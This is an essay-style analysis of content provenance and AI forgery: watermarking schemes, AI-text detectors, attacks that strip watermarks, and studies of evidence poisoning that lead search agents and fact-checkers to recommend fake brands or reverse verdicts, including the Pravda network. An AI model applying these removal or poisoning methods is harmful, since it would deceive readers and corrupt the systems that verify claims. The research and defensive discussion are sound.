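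An attacker could also use the joint check in a reversal attack. Pixel Seal adds its watermark to an existing picture, so it should work on real photographs too. An attacker could watermark a real photograph and re-sign it as a human edit, so that the joint check flags it as a disguised AI image. The photographer's signed original would reveal the deception if readers could find it.

### Which fixes make forgery harder for good?

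Only some of the main proposals would keep working as forgers' tools improve:

| Fix | What the forger would then need | Does the benefit last? |
|---|---|---|
| Include a trusted time token in the data the camera signs | The time service's key or its cooperation | Yes, while the cryptography holds |
| Sign the location with the picture | Equipment that feeds the camera a false GPS signal | Partly |
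| Check revocation by default | A new flaw or key after each discovery | Yes, if people discover fakes quickly |
| Sign the data at the sensor | A physical attack on the chip, or a screen to photograph | Yes for software attacks, no for screens |
| Measure depth | A scene with depth, or a way to fool the measurement | Uncertain |
| Compare the manifest with the watermark | A generator without a watermark, or a removal tool | No |
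| Keep a public store of signed originals | A record older than the photographer's | Yes, for pictures stored in time |

Revocation checks probably give the most benefit for the effort, since the software already exists and mostly needs a different default setting. They don't make the first fake any harder to produce, but they stop a forger from using the same flaw for thousands of fakes.

PetaPixel suggested that Nikon could refuse to sign combined exposures, or allow only signed pictures to be combined. Either change would fix this flaw with little inconvenience to photographers. But a camera has many other modes, and a forger needs a mistake in only one of them. Signing at the sensor is a more durable solution because it leaves far less software that must be free of mistakes.

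Showing readers which part of a picture changed doesn't make a reversal attack harder to carry out, since the attacker still needs only a minute and an editing program. It makes the attack less likely to work, but only if people look at the picture and not just the label.

Young and colleagues suggest a shared store of manifests as a research topic. If the photographer of the minister and the envelope had registered the signed original the day it was taken, anyone could later find it and see that it was older than the "AI-modified" copy. A more capable model can't backdate an entry in a store whose dates are secure. But a photographer who fears the minister may not want to register anything, and a bystander who filmed the scene may not know the store exists.

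## Can AI-made content be recognised cheaply instead?

Most genuine photographs and nearly all genuine writing have no signature, so a reader who trusted only signed items would miss much of what is true. The alternative is to identify AI-made content. AI companies can hide a mark in everything their models produce, or a detector can look for patterns typical of AI in unmarked content.

This strategy has a weakness that signing doesn't, because a forger wants to remove an AI company's mark, whereas a photographer wants to keep their signature. The forger can also choose which generator to use, edit the result and try again.

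### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a random number determines which one is chosen. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". A watermark uses choices like this one. A secret key and the last few words together determine which candidates are favoured, and the program picks those more often than chance would. "Grey" may be favoured in one sentence and not in the next, so a reader sees no pattern.

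A detector with the same key counts the matches. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a 55-word paragraph in which eight words could have been different. Seven of the eight match the key, when about four would match by chance. The usual test score measures how far the count is above chance. If half the words would match by luck, the score for n swappable words is

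z = (matches − n/2) ÷ (√n/2).

Seven matches out of eight gives a z of 2.1, which is weak evidence because ordinary text would score at least that high about 3.5% of the time. Seventy matches out of 80 gives a z of 6.7, which ordinary text would reach about once in 600 billion tries.

Counting matches takes very little computation. Li Chen and Kim, who developed a similar watermark, point out that the detector needs only the key and a simple hash function, not the AI model. An ordinary laptop could check thousands of documents.

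Favouring some words could make a model write worse, so newer methods are designed to leave its probabilities unchanged on average. Claude's watermark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, changes only the source of the random numbers. Anthropic compares it to a board game in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game plays the same, but someone who knows pi can later recognise its digits in the moves. OpenAI's method, textGrain, prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities that average out to the original ones. The key selects a set, and the model then makes a fresh random choice from it, so its answers to the same prompt vary more.

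That extra randomness makes the mark harder to find after editing, according to Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026). They consider a text of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) still carries the watermark and the model's uncertainty about each token is n^(−q). For long texts, textGrain can be detected if p + q < ½, provided the number of probability sets stays fixed. For Gumbel-max, an older method in which the key completely determines each choice, the condition is 2p + q < 1. Ignoring constant factors, in a text of 10,000 tokens where the model is about 90% sure of each one, Gumbel-max would be detectable if about 3% of the tokens still carried the watermark, while textGrain would need about 10%.

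### Where the text mark is weak

Text can only be watermarked where the model has a choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right continuation is "Mathematica", so no watermark can be added there. Mathematics, code and dry factual statements all have this problem, which matters because readers often want to check precise factual claims.

Watermarks are also harder to detect in short texts. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's test results at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. On psychology topics, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages. In a separate test in the 24 official EU languages, OpenAI found the mark in 69% of Spanish texts but only 42% of Romanian ones, before it strengthened the signal in languages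 where detection was weaker. The EU code of practice on marking AI content doesn't require watermarks in text under 200 tokens, which exempts most social media posts.

A watermark doesn't show that AI came up with the content. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that text may trigger the detector even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words to detect, but in a translation Claude chooses every word. A Romanian nurse's own account of a hospital scandal, translated into English by Claude, could carry as strong a watermark as an invented one.

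This makes reversal attacks easy on text too. Someone who wanted to discredit the nurse could circulate a version that Claude had reworded. The attacker wouldn't need the key, because Claude adds the mark.

### Marks in pictures and sound

A picture has much more room for a hidden signal. A 12-megapixel photograph contains 36 million colour values, and nobody can see the difference if each one changes by one step out of 256.

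In a simple scheme, a program uses a key to generate a pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value, and adds it to the picture. The detector multiplies each pixel value by the matching number in the pattern and sums the results. The positive and negative results roughly cancel in an unmarked picture, but the mark adds 1 to the total for every value. If a picture has a million values that typically vary by 50 steps, chance would shift the total by around 50,000 in either direction. The mark would add a million, which is 20 standard deviations and far stronger evidence than a paragraph of text can give.

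The simple scheme fails if somebody crops or resizes the picture, because the pattern no longer lines up. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark for images and audio, uses neural networks trained to add and find a signal that survives such changes. It can mark a finished picture, so OpenAI can use it on pictures from its own models. A text watermark, by contrast, has to go in while the model is choosing words.

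### OpenAI's public verification tool

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a web page in May 2026 where anyone can upload a picture to check whether it came from OpenAI. The tool is free and now also accepts audio and PDFs. For pictures, it looks for a C2PA manifest signed by OpenAI and, separately, a SynthID watermark, which may survive a screenshot that removes the manifest.

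A positive result means that an OpenAI tool probably processed the file, but it doesn't show how much of the content the tool made. A negative result means much less, according to *Content provenance*, OpenAI's guide for developers. Somebody may have removed the manifest and damaged the watermark, or the picture may come from an older OpenAI model or another company's generator. The guide tells users to treat a negative result as a lack of evidence, not as proof that a person made the picture.

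A negative result only slightly lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made. As a made-up example, suppose 10% of the pictures a newsroom receives are AI-made, OpenAI's tools made 30% of those, and the marks survive in 90% of OpenAI's pictures. The tool then catches 27% of the AI-made pictures. After a negative result, the chance that a picture is AI-made falls from 10% to about 7.5%. It would fall even less for a picture from a deliberate forger, who can use another generator.

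A public detector also helps forgers. Young and colleagues warn of "oracle attacks", in which someone repeatedly makes small changes to a watermarked picture and runs the detector until it no longer finds the mark. OpenAI limits the number of checks and forbids using them this way. It gives only approved researchers and similar institutions access to its text detector, citing the risk of missed marks and false alarms, so ordinary readers can't check a text for OpenAI's watermark.

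### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that, under two assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without making the content worse. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the watermarking method.

One assumption is that the attacker can judge quality, meaning how well a text or picture answers the original prompt. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

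Suppose the prompt asks for an essay. A detector that rarely flags human writing can flag only a small share of all possible good essays. The attacker starts with a marked essay, replaces a few words at random and keeps the change only if the essay is still as good. After many rounds, the result depends very little on the starting essay and is close to a random pick from the good essays, most of which are unmarked.

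Zhang and colleagues tried this on text from Llama 2, a small open model, with three watermarking methods. A weaker model generated the replacements, and other AI models checked the quality. The average watermark detection scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the usual threshold of 1.645. Comparisons by GPT-4, which was not used in the attack, favoured the originals only slightly.

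Zhang and colleagues justify the first assumption with the rule of thumb that "verification is easier than generation", so a model that can write a good essay can probably recognise one. Here that helps the forger, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that checking will become easier than faking. Better models also make both assumptions easier to satisfy, so watermarks protect less as forgers' tools improve.

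The proof does not rule out weaker watermarks, which can catch people who paste AI text unchanged, make cheating less convenient and help companies keep AI output out of their training data. The attack preserves only an essay's quality, so it may also change what the essay says. But this offers little protection if the prompt was "write an article accusing the minister of taking a bribe", because any convincing article with that accusation would serve the purpose.

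Ordinary editing is often enough to prevent detection. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection rate drops to 17% when a quarter of the words change. Image watermarks survive editing better, but OpenAI acknowledges that heavy cropping or compression can still make them undetectable.

### Generators that never add a mark

A forger doesn't need to remove a watermark if they use a model that doesn't add one. The weights of many capable models are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. A text watermark is usually a step in the program that picks each word, and whoever runs that program can leave that step out. Kimi-K2.5, one of these open models, was among the seven that wrote articles for *VEX-Bench*. Its articles cost only 1.11 cents each, compared with 0.13 cents for Grok-4.1-Fast, the cheapest of the seven.

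ChatGPT's text carries a watermark only in the EU, where the AI Act requires one, and business customers who use OpenAI's models through its API have to switch the watermark on. Anthropic is marking text from new Claude models worldwide, but it says it does so because it can't yet reliably limit the mark by region. A forger who plans ahead can therefore avoid the text watermark with almost no extra effort.

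### Detecting AI text without a mark

Early detectors that needed no watermark performed poorly. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written texts in a difficult test set, and withdrew it within six months. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) called it "impossible to reliably detect all AI-written text". Later that year, Zhang and colleagues cited evidence that several detectors were biased against non-native English speakers. Other researchers had proved that any detector must fail if AI text becomes statistically close enough to human text.

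That proof still holds, but AI text hasn't come that close to human text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on a large collection of human and AI texts. The best, a commercial product called Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text. Its accuracy mostly held up on passages under 50 words and on texts that had been through "humanizer" tools, which rewrite AI text to evade detection.

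General-purpose AI models have now caught up. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave ten models one document at a time and asked whether a human or an AI had written the prose, and which had come up with the ideas. The models had no web access and no writing samples to compare. They judged 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including news, essays, fiction and academic writing.

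Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same as Pangram's current version. Of 9,687 English documents known to be fully human, it flagged one and Pangram flagged none. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. (The team includes people from Pangram Labs and Google DeepMind, which make two of the detectors in the comparison.)

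Memorised test data doesn't seem to explain the results, since accuracy on new stories was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than on the older fiction. False alarms were more common on news. Among 1,000 articles published after the models' release, the models flagged 0.5% to 5% of those that Pangram considered human. Nobody could confirm who wrote the flagged articles, so some may have been AI-written.

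The difference matters when most texts are human. Suppose AI wrote 100,000 out of a million articles and the detector catches 97% of them:

| False-alarm rate | Human articles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90 | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 96% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 68% |

Mixed writing is harder to classify. When a person had the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose, the best models judged the prose correctly about 80% of the time. This is partly because the test counted any text that had passed through a model as AI prose. In the most lightly edited versions from one dataset, the AI had typically changed only 2% of the words.

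Individual verdicts can also be inconsistent. The essayist deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, reports that Pangram classified a 300-word passage of his as entirely AI-written, then classified the 5,000-word essay containing it as entirely human, both with high confidence. When he split the passage into smaller pieces, Pangram classified those as human too. He says he wrote all of it himself. Emily (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, objects more generally to treating benchmark accuracy as proof about a particular text. That objection seems right when someone's reputation is at stake, even if the detector is almost always correct.

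Detection costs more than reading a watermark. Desai and colleagues paid 2.7 cents per document with GPT-6.1 Sol, for documents averaging 751 words. Pangram's standard price is 5 cents per 100 words, or 15 cents for a 300-word article. The *VEX-Bench* agent checked the claims in articles of about that length for 18 cents per article, so detecting whether AI wrote an article can cost nearly as much as checking its claims.

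A forger can use the same detectors to screen drafts before submitting them. If 3% of AI-written drafts pass, each independently of the others, a forger who pays 0.13 cents for a draft from Grok and 2.7 cents to test it will spend about 94 cents on average for each one that passes. That is roughly 700 times the cost of writing one draft. If failed attempts carry no penalty, the forger can skip the test and submit every draft, for about 4 cents per success.

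It is unclear whether the detectors' lead will last. They rely on habits of AI writing, such as hedging assertions and stating morals outright, and someone could train a model out of these habits by rewarding it when a detector classifies its text as human. So far, though, detectors have improved faster than AI writing has become more humanlike.

In 2024, OpenAI previewed a classifier that estimated whether an image was AI-made even if it had no mark. The company's current public tool checks only for marks and doesn't assess unmarked images. Young and colleagues treat AI-based detectors as a complement to signed records and watermarks. OpenAI's tools don't cover video because the company has discontinued Sora, its video generator.

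### What a perfect detector would leave unchecked

Suppose a free detector could identify AI writing without ever making a mistake. A news site receives 1,000 articles, 400 written by AI and 600 by people, and 5% of each group are false. If the site rejects everything AI wrote, it loses 380 true articles along with 20 false ones, and still publishes 30 false articles written by people.

AI often writes true sentences. In *VEX-Bench*, GPT-5.4 often did so even when asked for false ones. People also write falsehoods without AI. OpenAI's help page warns that its provenance signals don't guarantee accuracy.

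If a site used a perfect detector to accept only human prose, a forger would have to write each false article by hand. At 15 minutes per article and $30 an hour, that would cost $7.50 instead of 0.13 cents with Grok, and a million articles would cost $7.5 million instead of $1,300. Checking an article with an AI agent would still cost 18 cents, much less than faking one. But somebody would have to do the checking, and the agent would make mistakes. Honest writers would also lose the use of AI, including people who rely on it to translate their work.

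### When the claim is about origin

Sometimes the dispute is about where the content came from. If an audio clip is supposed to be a secret recording of a minister, evidence that AI generated the voice shows that the clip isn't genuine. The same applies to an essay that a student claims to have written, or a hotel review by someone who claims to have stayed there. A watermark alone may not prove that the clip is fake, because somebody could have used an AI tool to remove noise from a genuine recording, but it gives the listener a good reason to ask for the original file.

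A model can sometimes identify the person who wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. This ability might help expose a statement falsely attributed to a well-known writer, although a forger can ask a model to imitate that writer's style. It could also expose the whistleblower behind a genuine document. It doesn't work for writers unfamiliar to the model. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of the writers of 91 stories by such people.

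Knowing the origin also helps against networks of fake accounts, where even a weak detector can be useful because it has many texts to test. Suppose an account has posted 50 long comments in Romanian, and the detector catches 42% of watermarked texts with a 1% false-alarm rate. We would expect about 21 positives if ChatGPT wrote all the comments with its watermark on, and less than one if a person wrote them.

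If 500 such accounts claim to belong to local residents whom a hospital turned away, finding the watermark in their comments doesn't show that the hospital treated everyone. Some of the accounts could belong to real patients who used ChatGPT to tidy up their complaints. But if one operator generated all the comments, a reader should no longer treat them as the word of 500 separate witnesses.

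## Can comparing sources expose a fabrication cheaply?

Five hundred genuine patients would be convincing witnesses because they could hardly all invent the same story by chance. A true account also tends to agree with other records, since the same events produced both. A checker may need to find only one contradiction to expose a false account, which the forger has to make agree with all of those records.

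### Why some lies are hard to fit into the record

Suppose someone claims that a fire closed a city's main bridge on Tuesday afternoon. If it did, buses took another route, the fire service logged a call and map apps showed a traffic jam. A checker can look up any one of these. To pass all three checks, a forger would have to alter records held by a bus company, a fire service and a map company, and a model that writes better prose doesn't help with that.

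Details make a fabricated story more vivid but also easier to expose. If a forger gets each detail to match the record 90% of the time, a story with 12 checkable details has a 28% chance of containing no contradiction. With 40 details, the chance is 1.5%.

A photograph can be checked against records that no one can alter, such as the sun's position. In London in late December, the sun gets no higher than about 15 degrees above the horizon, so a person standing on level ground casts a shadow at least 3.7 times their height. A sunny picture with shorter shadows can't show London at Christmas. This is a good check against an old photograph with a new caption, because the forger didn't choose where the shadows fell.

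But forgers can use public records too. Before inventing a story, an AI agent can look up the weather, the bus timetable and the angle of the sun, and leave out anything that doesn't fit. Comparing sources therefore catches careless lies more reliably than careful ones. It gives the checker an advantage even against a careful forger only when the central claim itself would have left traces in records that the forger can't change. For example, a false report that a bridge is closed conflicts with records of traffic crossing it, but a made-up story about a minister taking a bribe in a parked car conflicts with nothing, because there is no recording of what happened in the car.

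A missing record can also count against a claim, but only if a true event would probably have left one. If a satellite would detect nine out of ten fires of the claimed size, finding no trace cuts the odds that the fire happened to a tenth of what they were. If it would detect only one in ten, finding no trace barely lowers the odds.

When news first breaks, there are few sources to compare. Ten minutes after an explosion there may be two posts and no official record, so there is almost nothing to contradict a false report. By the next day there may be hospital figures, insurance claims and pictures from many angles. These make a large public lie harder to maintain, but by then many people have read it.

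### How much agreement is worth

When no record settles a claim, people look for several sources that agree. The value of this *corroboration* depends almost entirely on whether the sources are independent.

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. It is then reported by a source that is three times as likely to report such a claim if it is true as if it is false. The report multiplies the odds by 3, giving 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. Five independent sources of this quality would multiply the original odds by 3⁵, or 243, giving 27 to 1, or about 96%. But if four of the sources copied the first, their reports add no evidence, and the chance stays at 25%.

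A reader often doesn't know which of these is the case, and even a slight suspicion of copying does a lot of damage. Suppose each source would report the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, and that the five are either fully independent or all repeating one source:

| Chance that the five reports have one origin | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
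| 1% | 80% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 100% | 25% |

The fall is steep because five independent sources would all make the same mistake only about three times in 10,000. Copying is a much more likely explanation for five matching false reports, even if copying is rare.

### Agreement between unreliable witnesses

Philosophers have argued about whether agreement among witnesses can create credibility when no single witness deserves any trust. Laurence BonJour suggested in 1985 that it could. If the witnesses are independent and their stories match closely enough, he thought, the only good explanation is that they are telling the truth.

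Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), and Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), use probability to analyze agreement between witnesses. Agreement makes a claim more probable only if the witnesses are at least partly independent and each has some credibility of their own. A witness with no credibility would make the same report equally often whether it was true or false, so the report multiplies the odds of the claim by 1, and a thousand such reports still leave the odds unchanged.

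BonJour was right that sources with only a little credibility can strongly support a claim when they agree independently. Suppose a car in a hit-and-run had one of 1,000 plausible number plates. Each of two witnesses has a 10% chance of having read the plate and otherwise names one at random. A plate named by one witness has about a 10% chance of being right. If both independently name the same plate, the chance rises to about 93%, because two random guesses would rarely match. If one witness told the other what to say, the chance stays at about 10%. If neither could see the road, the plate they agree on is no more likely than any of the other 999.

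Both books also prove that no measure of how well statements fit together can guarantee that a better-fitting set is more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent and equally reliable. A reader who finds that the parts of a story fit together has therefore learned less than it seems, and also has to know where those parts came from.

### When one forger writes all the sources

Five apparently separate accounts of the same event cost less than a cent at the price *VEX-Bench* found for Grok's articles. Each can have its own style, named expert and slightly different details, as real accounts do.

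In a televised consumer investigation in China in March 2026, investigators made up a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and filled the web with fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials for it. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices, according to *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Bi and colleagues tested this on ten AI agents with 120 shopping questions. The agents searched a private copy of the web with 72,039 genuine pages and 770 planted ones that promoted invented brands. At Grok's price, 770 pages would cost about a dollar. The claim about each brand and the number of pages stayed the same, but the pages were presented at three levels. The first simply asserted the claim, the second worked it into natural-looking guides and reviews, and the third added apparent support such as ratings,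 certificates and test reports.

The researchers also ran every test with and without a prompt warning the agents about manipulated pages. Among warned agents that encountered a planted page, 28.6% recommended the fake brand at the first level, 36.3% at the second and 38.6% at the third. These agents looked up and read independent evidence about 17% of the time at every level, so less checking does not explain why the better fakes succeeded more often. Bi and colleagues call this the "corroboration trap".

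Results varied a lot between models. With the warning, Kimi-K3 recommended the fake brand 18.8% of the time at the third level, compared with 42.9% for GPT-5.6-sol, and some models did worse at the second level than at the third. Letting a model reason at length before answering also cut the rate by 9 to 20 percentage points in the two models tested. The warning made agents use about 25% more text and nearly two more searches or page visits per question, while the forger's pages cost about the same at every level.

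### Planting evidence for a fact-checker

*Evidence poisoning* means planting false documents where a person or a fact-checking system will look for evidence. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) counts 13 published methods that tamper with evidence and 38 that alter the claim. In one experiment it describes, accuracy fell as planted evidence increased, and claims without enough genuine evidence to settle them were the most vulnerable.

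The attack needs few documents. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacked two systems, DEFAME and InFact, that split a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. It used only claims that the systems had already judged correctly, about 270 for each system. Claims had about 820 genuine pieces of evidence on average, and the attack added 1% more, roughly eight passages of up to 30 words. This reversed 42% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46% of InFact's. Adding 8% instead reversed 64% and 60%.

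Eight passages among 820 can do this because the systems read only the five passages that best match each search, and the attackers wrote theirs to match. Planted passages made up 65% of what DEFAME retrieved but only 25% of what InFact retrieved. InFact was still fooled slightly more often, so reading mostly genuine evidence was not enough protection.

The attackers also used the systems' explanations of their original verdicts to learn which evidence mattered most. Using these explanations to decide where to concentrate the fakes raised the success rate by up to 12 percentage points. Fact-checkers explain their verdicts so that readers can check them, but the explanations also help forgers.

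The danger is probably smaller than it looks in this test, because both systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the attackers put their passages straight into the evidence store. On the open web, they would first have to get a search engine to rank the passages highly.

A forger can also damage a fact-checker before anyone uses it. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, added five false sentences per claim to the evidence that a small fact-checking model learned from. These sentences were 3.1% of one collection and 7.4% of another, but made up as much as 35% of the search results used for training. In the worst case, the model's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell by 47%, from 0.28 to 0.15.

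The final test used clean evidence, so these results show the effect of bad training, not of planted search results. The worst case comes from a single run on a hard task with six possible verdicts, where the model already performed poorly. On a task with three verdicts, the largest fall was 15%. But Qazi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker could put malicious content into widely used training collections, including copies of Wikipedia, for under $60.

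### Changing only the wording of a claim

A forger can sometimes defeat a comparison of sources without planting new ones. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) reworded 1,642 claims, about half of them true, while trying to keep their factual meaning. Some versions replaced a familiar name with an indirect description, and others buried the main point among irrelevant facts. The evidence on the web stayed the same, but the fact-checking systems often searched for the wrong things or misread what they found.

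| System | Accuracy on original claims | Accuracy on reworded claims |
|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% |

On a set like this, guessing would score about 50%. Some of the drop may come from real changes in meaning. In the final count, Ou and colleagues accepted versions that people judged to have kept the original's intent, even if they scored lower on automatic tests of similarity.

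This attack seems easier to counter than planted evidence. A system could restate the claim in plain words, show the user the restatement and search for it. Ou and colleagues suggest checking the system's interpretation and searches before it gives a verdict. The attack also has a drawback for the forger, because a claim that confuses a fact-checker is likely to be less persuasive to people.

### The Pravda network

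The Pravda network, a group of about 150 Moscow-based websites, is the best-known real attempt to plant evidence for AI systems. It published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 66 per site per day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A reader should therefore count the same story on all 150 sites as one source at most.

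In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. The chatbots debunked the claims in another 48% and were inconclusive in 18%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda*. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argue in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network publishes for AI models, not human readers.

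In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disagree. They put 13 questions to four chatbots from two countries, repeating each several times. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that only Pravda had covered. They attribute these results to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, rather than to a successful effort to "groom" the models.

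They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that repeated it. The first two criticisms seem fair. The third is harder to reconcile with The Decoder's breakdown, which lists debunked claims separately.

The two explanations are also partly compatible. If a chatbot searches the web and finds only Pravda, then Pravda has filled a data void. A forger who understood this would choose topics that nobody else covers, or invent an event that nobody else could have covered. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. But their results count against the stronger claim that 3.6 million articles have changed what chatbots say about well-covered subjects.

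The citations could do harm even without persuading the chatbot, since a forger may only want a settled question to look open. Excluding four answers that used Pravda links to support a false claim, about a third of the answers citing Pravda presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

Newer studies have found rates higher than 5%, at least on obscure topics. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study in which the British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about false claims. The claims came from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or strengthened the claims, and 52% rebutted them.

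*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a report by the disinformation-monitoring group GDI, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen because mainstream outlets had barely covered them. Both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers, though often with a caveat. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of those answers and Claude in 28%.

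| Study | Models | Subject of the questions | Answers that backed the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | False stories from Pravda | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 4 | Well-known and obscure Pravda claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 (from InternetUA) | 5 | Claims from one propaganda organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |

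The studies used different models and definitions, so the table can't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference in their results. A typical user would see these claims at a far lower rate than any in the table, because few people ask about a village that only one side's press has mentioned.

The operators also seem to be trying to make their sources look independent. Another InternetUA report, *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from Russia's Social Design Agency. According to the documents, the agency planned Wikipedia-style encyclopedias, news outlets and fake think tanks, which would look like different kinds of source. A project for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages. At least three of the fake encyclopedias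 went online before their hosting company blocked them.

### Reading more than the forger can plant

One defence is to design a system so that a few planted passages can't suppress the genuine ones. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) describes a method that preserves the information in the genuine passages as long as the attacker controls fewer passages than the system reads, but notes that the system may still base its answer on the planted ones.

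A stricter version would get a separate answer from each passage and take a majority vote. If a system reads ten passages and three are fake, the genuine ones win seven to three, but with six fakes they lose. If it reads 100 passages, the forger needs 51 fakes, but 50 more articles from Grok cost 6.5 cents. The forger pays that once, while every checker has to do the extra reading.

Filters that remove suspicious passages have a similar limit. Qazi and colleagues built one that keeps the ten of 20 search results that best match the others in meaning and vocabulary. It caught 70% to 86% of the false sentences, and on the harder task it recovered 73% to 80% of the lost accuracy. It did almost no harm when there was no attack. An earlier filter caught only 27% to 38% of these false sentences, although its developers had reported 94% accuracy against clumsier fakes.

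The false sentences in that test came from an attacker who knew nothing about the new filter, and Qazi and colleagues say that a better-informed attacker could write sentences that fit in. The filter also assumes that most search results are genuine. In a data void where nine pages repeat a fabrication and one contradicts it, the filter would probably remove the correct page.

Neither defence gives the checker a lasting advantage, because both work only if the forger plants too few fake pages, and planting more takes almost no effort. They work best on well-covered subjects, where a search engine has plenty of genuine pages to rank above the fakes. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), another survey, describes "jamming" documents, which a forger can plant to make the correct evidence harder to retrieve.

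### Tracing reports to a common origin

A checker can count the separate origins of a claim rather than the pages that repeat it. This takes little work when pages credit their source. GDI asked both models whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. It had not, but Russian state media had said so. Claude replied that all the reports it could find came from state media quoting the Russian defence ministry, and that it had found no independent confirmation. It correctly counted origins rather than pages, and did so in one search session. Mistral also named the ministry but answered "Yes". Asked the same question eight times, it gave answers ranging from a flat yes to saying that there was no evidence.

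Claim-matching software can find copies and close rewordings even without such credits. But two honest reporters at the same event also write similar articles, so similarity doesn't prove copying. A forger can also credit a different invented eyewitness on each page, leaving no shared origin to find. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) proposes a defence based on comparing claims across sources and tests it against this kind of attack, using several planted documents that support one another.

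The checker can get around this by counting all unknown sources as one until somebody shows that they are separate. A forger then gains nothing by writing a thousand of them. The rule adds no work or expense for the checker, and it keeps working however well AI writes. But it also discounts sources that really are independent. If 40 people unknown to the checker and unconnected to each other film a police shooting, their accounts count as one until someone establishes who they are, which takes time and money.

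### Weighting sources by their record

Knowing who published a claim can help more than fact-checking its content. Schlichtkrull gave 19 AI models 60 made-up situations in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked whether to include it in a summary for the user. Without help, the models included between 62% and 98% of the documents. With a fact-check of the content, they included between 3% and 77%, and with a warning about the source instead, between 0% and 50%. The warning worked better than the fact-check for every model. With both, the worst model included 32%.

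A model that rejected every document would also score 0%, so these figures don't show how well the models would handle honest sources. The warnings also depend on someone having already investigated the source. But one investigation covers everything the source publishes, so it takes much less work per article than checking each claim.

Blocking known offenders is the simplest use of a record. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in search results for 30 of 34 questions without the list and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 out of 34, too few to tell the difference), perhaps because other sites carried the same stories. A blocked publisher can also register a new domain for a few dollars, so a new site needs to start with no credibility.

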